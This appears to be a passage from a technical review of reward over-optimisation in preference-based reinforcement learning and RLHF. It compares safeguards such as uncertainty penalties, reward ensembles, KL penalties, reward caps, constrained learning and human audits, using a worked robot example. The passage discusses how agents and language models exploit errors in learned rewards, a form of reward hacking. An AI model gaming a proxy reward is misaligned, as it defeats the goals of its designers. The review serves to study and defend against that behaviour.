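The closest evidence from skill discovery comes from HaSD, which adds a learned reward to a diversity reward. Hussonnois and colleagues reduced the number of simulated preference labels in the round room with four hazards, where they usually use 1,280 (ten rounds of 128 comparisons). HaSD's alignment, measured with the true reward, fell as the number of labels fell. With 40 labels, it was about the same as that of LSD, which uses no preferences. The shortage of labels had a larger effect on the version of SMERL with a learned reward, which optimises that reward before it adds diversity.

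We would expect this from over-optimisation, because fewer labels should leave more errors in the reward, and those errors should do more harm to the method that optimises the reward harder. It also fits the 2026 scaling law, in which a small set of labels can support only a small gain.

But a reward that contained no useful information could produce the same results. If it gave every state the same score, that part of HaSD's reward would be constant. The agent would then learn only from the diversity reward, the same one LSD uses, so the two methods would be equally well aligned without any over-optimisation. SMERL would do worse because it would treat some arbitrary behaviour as the best available and look for variety around it.

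Over-optimisation could push HaSD's alignment below LSD's, or make it fall during training while the learned reward rises. The reported results show neither, as they compare finished skills and leave out the learned reward. A test that better distinguishes the two explanations would keep the 40 labels, gradually increase the weight w on the learned reward, and record both rewards. Alignment should stay near LSD's at moderate w if the learned reward is uninformative, but fall below it if the reward is misleading.

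The learned reward may have retained some information even when labels were very scarce, because the version of HaSD that takes w as an input still produced skills with a range of alignment values. However, its combined score for coverage and alignment fell and varied more between runs. The alignment values are also hard to interpret because the true reward in this room depends partly on distance. A lower value could mean that the skills entered more hazards or simply that they stayed closer to the start.

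The check with 1,400 human labels doesn't settle the question either, because the clips came from earlier HaSD runs, which had already produced diverse behaviour. A new agent collecting its own clips would probably start with much poorer coverage, and over-optimisation is most likely when coverage is poor.

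## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

A region where the learned reward is high is not necessarily one where the learned reward is accurate, and CDP's cut-off checks only the score. One way to require both properties is to subtract a measure of uncertainty from each score, and to keep state s only if

r̂(s) − k × u(s) ≥ τ

Here u(s) estimates how far the score could be wrong, and k sets how cautious the rule is. With τ at 0.8 and k at 1, three states in the robot's room might compare like this:

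| State | True reward | Learned reward | Uncertainty | After deduction | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the dock | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Top of the stairs | 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | No |
| Far corner of the floor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | No |

All three pass the ordinary cut-off. The deduction removes the stairs, but it also removes a good corner that appears in few labelled clips. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues for such deductions with an example of two actions whose estimated rewards are almost equal. Ordinary training favours the action with the slightly higher estimate, even if that estimate is much less certain.

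The rule only works if u(s) is large where the score is wrong, which is hard to arrange.

### Staying close to the data

Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, avoid estimating uncertainty. Their method, PRC, learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and forbids actions that are unusual in it:

1. Fit a reward to people's comparisons of recorded clips.
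2. Train another network to imitate the recordings, so that it predicts the typical action in each state.
3. Allow only actions within a chosen distance of that prediction.
4. Train a policy to maximise the learned reward using only those actions.

Suppose the recorded robot usually passes the table at 0.5 metres per second, and the agent may differ from that speed by at most 0.1. The agent can choose any speed from 0.4 to 0.6. A KL penalty would discourage a speed of 2 metres per second, but PRC rules it out however high its learned reward is.

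The researchers tested PRC on nine datasets from three simulated robots, with a million simulated comparisons in each. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard offline method with the true reward | 81.2 |
| PRC | 74.4 |
| Standard offline method with the learned reward | 65.3 |
| Learned reward with a KL penalty | 58.9 |
| Learned reward with no restriction | 57.9 |
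| Imitation only | 48.8 |

These scores describe the best policy each method found at any point in training, so they don't show any later decline. The training curves are more direct evidence. In the examples shown, learned and true performance moved together under PRC, but sometimes in opposite directions with a KL penalty or no restriction. However, part of PRC's advantage came from the restriction making the learned reward easier to optimise, since PRC's policies usually scored higher on that reward too.

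PRC restricts which actions the robot can take, but not which states it can reach. The imitation network predicts an action even in places it has never seen, so a series of small permitted deviations could still take the robot to the stairs. The method also needs recordings of reasonably good behaviour. A skill-discovery agent starts with almost none, and strict limits based on its first clips would stop it from discovering much.

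*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its reward model also predicts how likely each next token is in its own training data. If the policy chooses a token with essentially no chance of appearing there (an unsupported token), training treats that choice as leading to the worst possible reward. Other tokens keep their ordinary values. In the paper's experiments, a proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when they included unsupported ones.

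This method, BSPO, was compared with a KL penalty, a reward ceiling and two kinds of ensemble, using proxies of three sizes. Most of the alternatives over-optimised, but with BSPO the proxy and gold rewards both kept rising, and it reached the highest gold reward. This is good evidence that poor coverage caused much of the damage. But even among supported responses, the proxy got about a quarter of comparisons wrong, and BSPO does not address those errors.

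### When reward networks disagree

Researchers can measure uncertainty by training several reward networks, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) studies three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four networks score the top of the stairs 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.45. The mean is 0.84, so the stairs pass a cut-off of 0.8. Using the lowest score instead would exclude them, and so would subtracting the variance once from the mean, which gives about 0.79. But if the fourth network had given 0.96, the stairs would pass under all three rules.

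Ensembles are still the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors weaken them. If J networks have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent networks. At a correlation of 0.5, four networks are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.98. In the researchers' tests with real reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

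They also prove that an error shared by every network can't be detected from the networks' scores. Suppose every network scores the stairs 0.95. The true reward might be 0.95, or 0 with the same error in every network. The scores and the disagreement between networks would be identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a new human label, can tell them apart.

Averaging still helps when some of the error is independent. For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab bound how far the selected response's average score overstates its quality, apart from any constant offset, by

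√(2v ln K)

where v measures the spread of the average score's error and K is the number of candidates. Halving v allows K to rise from 30 to 900 before the bound returns to its old value. The practical gains in their test were modest. On school maths problems, averaging five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

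*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of suitably unbiased proxies approaches the best achievable true reward, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n proxies. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many proxies. The paper also notes that networks fine-tuned from the same base model often share mistakes. If none of the labelled clips shows the stairs, our robot's networks could also share mistakes, simply because they all have to extrapolate the stairs' score from the same examples of floor. Averaging five networks worked well for McKinney and colleagues, presumably because their networks made different mistakes in the unfamiliar area.

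### Cheaper uncertainty, and too much caution

An ensemble also has to keep several networks in memory during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single network's last hidden layer instead. If e is the list of numbers in that layer for a given response, the uncertainty is

u = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b is a constant and the matrix M summarises the same numbers for all the labelled examples. Suppose the layer has two numbers, one for floor and one for stairs. The labels include 100 floor states and one stair state, and M starts from the identity matrix. A new floor state then has an uncertainty of b × √(1/101), or about 0.10b, and a new stair state has b × √(1/2), or about 0.71b.

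The method fails if this layer doesn't tell stairs and floor apart, because the stairs then get the floor's low uncertainty. CDP's variant that uses the layer to distinguish skills fails in the same case.

The accompanying training method, AdvPO, is also less cautious than deducting uncertainty from each score separately. Suppose the network's scores for the robot passing the table on the left and on the right could each be wrong by 0.2, but in opposite directions. Separate deductions take 0.2 from both routes, although they can't both be worse than estimated. AdvPO uses the single plausible reward function that is worst for the whole policy, so a policy that uses both routes equally loses nothing. In dialogue and summarisation tests that included human judgements, AdvPO did better than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty methods.

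Recent methods try to make the uncertainty estimates more reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts an interval for each reward and calibrates its width on held-out examples. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution. However, calibration is only as good as the held-out examples, which can't represent situations that nobody has labelled.

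*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures uncertainty using disagreement between annotators as well as between networks, and multiplies uncertain rewards by a factor below one instead of subtracting a penalty. This needs care with preference rewards because their zero point is arbitrary, and shrinking a negative score raises it. Halving −10, for example, gives −5.

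*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data do more reward hacking when they later learn online. The paper also describes how a policy that maximises an ensemble's mean finds responses that some members score too highly. A designer who deducts reward for uncertainty should therefore test the agent again after any later training that omits the deduction.

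### Penalties for moving away and limits on the score

A KL penalty needs no extra reward network, and it can help when the starting policy is already good. When Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the KL coefficient λ from 0.01 to 0.1 while training a language model, the learned reward fell but the model's win rate improved (*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*).

In PRC's robot tests, adding a KL penalty raised the average score by only one point. Dai and colleagues found that even policies kept fairly close to the starting policy could over-optimise, while BSPO's gold reward kept rising at larger divergences. They suggest that the area around the starting policy only partly overlaps with the area where the proxy is accurate. A penalty loose enough to allow all the good behaviour would therefore also let the policy reach areas where the proxy is wrong, and tightening it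 would exclude some of that good behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail altogether when scores are heavy-tailed. The penalty has a more basic drawback in skill discovery, where it would hold the agent near its initial, almost random movements.

An upper limit on reward is meant to stop optimisation where the proxy ceases to be useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a small dialogue model on two rewards, one for wording and one for matching the intent of a human reply. They used an average of other text-quality measures as the true reward. This average rose and then fell as either reward increased, and they call the turning point a proxy point.

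Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its proxy point. During training, the weight on each reward rises when that reward is too low and can become negative when it is too high, which pushes the reward back down. The method gave better final performance than ordinary PPO and held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting these targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

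The researchers needed ten training runs and repeated access to the true reward to find the proxy points. They also developed a version that searches for them within a single run, but it still has to query the true reward. For a robot, that would mean stopping regularly to ask people how well it is doing.

Different behaviours can also meet the same limit on the average score. When Dai and colleagues tested a method of this kind, the proxy reward stayed near its limit while the gold reward continued to change. If the top of the stairs scores 0.95 and idling scores 0, our robot could meet an average limit of 0.8 by spending 84% of its time at the top of the stairs and idling for the rest.

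Fu and colleagues limit each response's reward instead. They subtract the score of a reference response and put the difference d through a sigmoid function:

reward = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The sigmoid maps a difference of 0 to 0.5, a difference of 2 to 0.88 and a difference of 5 to 0.993. Raising the difference from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains little from extreme scores.

After one pass through the training prompts, their method achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8% against the starting model, compared with 0.1% for training on the raw score. Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1, much as CDP does, achieved 67.0%, but clipping them to within one standard deviation of a running average failed completely. The sigmoid mainly kept performance high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training in time, but it barely raised peak performance. It also helped less with GRPO,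 which has no separate network for estimating future reward. The researchers suspect that bounded rewards work largely by keeping that network stable.

A sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it can't change which states pass a cut-off that is transformed in the same way. Adding an upper cut-off could change which states pass. In the room where 100 hazard cells score 0.95 and no good cell scores above 0.94, adding an upper limit of 0.94 to the lower limit of 0.5 would remove every hazard and no good cells. If the hazards scored 0.6, the same upper limit would remove none of them. A designer needs human labels at several score levels to know which situation applies.

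### Safety rules outside the learned reward

A designer can also define safety separately and make it a condition:

maximise expected learned reward, subject to: expected safety cost ≤ a chosen limit

In the earlier HaSD example, the diversity reward made a step across the stairs worthwhile despite its low learned reward. If that step has a safety cost of 1 and the limit is 0, no diversity reward, however large, makes it acceptable. Applying the safety cost at every step would also address CDP's unsafe routes.

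Someone has to know the hazards to write a safety rule. If people label hazards instead, the safety cost becomes another learned proxy with its own errors. The agent may also break the rule many times before it learns to follow it.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study comparisons from people who want different things but all avoid the same dangers. They prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough shared dislike of danger, a single learned reward ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. But the learned reward also reflects the majority's other preferences. In one test, most of the labels came from people who wanted the robot to stand still, and the learned reward for slow movement was too high. When such a reward was added to a new task's reward, the results depended heavily on how much weight the learned reward was given.

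Lin and Brown learn safe skills from preferences and train a controller to combine them using only the new task's reward. This greatly reduced safety costs, with task performance similar to that of methods given the true safety cost. Unlike existing methods that learn a separate constraint, theirs needs neither a known task reward nor separate safety labels, but its protection depends on how safe the learned skills are.

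In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people to give a reason for each preference. If a person just likes clip A better, the training label might be 0.75, which fits best when the two clips' total scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the person prefers A because clip B was unsafe, the label might be 1, and training keeps pushing the scores further apart. The clips come from people driving in a simulator learned from recorded trips, so they can include accidents without anyone having a real one. Using the reasons improved the aspects of safety that people chose to mark, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

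Both studies measure safety and task performance, but neither was designed to test over-optimisation. They do not track whether safety gets worse as the agent optimises the learned reward harder.

### Naming behaviours instead of comparing them

The 2026 skill-discovery method of Hussonnois and colleagues replaces comparisons with semantic labels. A person watches one clip and either names the behaviour, such as "running", or marks it irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and each skill is assigned one of the relevant names. The skill then earns

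log (predicted probability of its assigned name)

in addition to rewards for exploration and diversity. The weight on this term starts at 0 and grows as labels accumulate, so the predictor has little influence while it has seen few examples.

Semantic labels can correct an error that comparisons within a bad region miss, because a person can mark visible features, such as the stairs and the edge of the glass table, as irrelevant.

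The researchers tested this in a two-dimensional room with between 2 and 16 target sectors, and on four simulated robots. In the room, HaSD's coverage dropped markedly once there were four sectors, while the new method covered them more evenly. On the robots, the new method still beat a method without human feedback when given only 40 labels. The researchers also supplied 400 labels for the room themselves in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those from simulated labels, although the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time.

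To avoid wasting labels, the method mostly shows people clips that the predictor already rates as relevant. This raised the share of labels in which people named a relevant behaviour from as little as 2% to over half in every robot task, but it leaves fewer examples of what to avoid. Relevant behaviour can also be unsafe, as when a robot drives to the dock but breaks the table on the way.

The experiments did not test over-optimisation, because they did not compare predicted with true relevance as training continued. A policy might still find odd movements that the predictor classifies as running with high confidence. In the room, the experiments did measure the share of finished skills that truly reached a relevant sector, which would expose some false inclusions.

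### Auditing a confined agent

Since scores alone can't reveal a shared error, every safeguard above needs a check by people. A designer could audit a confined agent as follows:

1. Freeze the learned reward and the cut-off, and draw states evenly from the high-reward region.
2. Have people judge whether each state is acceptable, without seeing its score.
3. Estimate the share of false inclusions and its margin of error.
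4. Repeat at several cut-offs.
5. Sample states outside the region to look for false exclusions.
6. Run each skill several times and have people watch the whole trajectory.

Suppose people reject 3 of 100 sampled states. The best estimate is that 3% of the region is bad, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. In a region of 2,000 cells, that is about 12 to 170 bad cells. If the agent spreads 20 skills evenly over the region, the chance that at least one leads to a bad cell is 46% at the best estimate, 12% at the lower end and 83% at the upper end. Finding 12 bad states in 400 would narrow the interval to about 1.6% to 5.2%. Finding none in 100 would still leave an upper limit of 3.6%.

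The number also doesn't measure severity. Three rejected states may be acceptable if they are dull corners, but probably not if the robot could fall downstairs there. If people wrongly reject 2% of good states, about two of the three rejections could be false alarms, so someone should recheck all three and some of the accepted states.

Checking several cut-offs shows whether the errors lie at the highest scores. In the room with hazards at 0.95, a sample of 100 from above τ = 0.5 would contain about 5 hazards, which might seem tolerable. Only 7 or 8 of the 100 would score above 0.9, too few to judge a stricter cut-off. A separate sample of 30 from above 0.9 would contain about 20 hazards, so the designer would know not to raise the cut-off. If the designer picks the cut-off with the best result, that result may be partly luck, so the chosen cut-off needs to be checked on a fresh sample.

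Sampling outside the region is harder because CDP stores only states the agent has visited. A designer would need a simulator or would have to place the robot in new positions by hand. If 5 of 100 states sampled from the 8,000 excluded cells are good, the designer would estimate 400 false exclusions, with a 95% interval from about 130 to 900.

Watching trajectories catches unsafe routes between acceptable states, but someone who watches only a few runs can miss an occasional accident. If a skill hits the table on one run in ten, a person watching five runs has a 59% chance of seeing no collision. This step takes the most human time, and for a dangerous robot it should be done in a simulator first.

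The audit gives an estimate for one version of the agent, not a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a formal limit on selection error with 80 pairs of answers, but the margin was too wide for the limit to be useful. They calculate that a useful limit would take around 100,000 pairs. A few hundred labels can still expose a serious problem if people repeat the audit after the reward changes and don't reuse labels that were used to train the reward.
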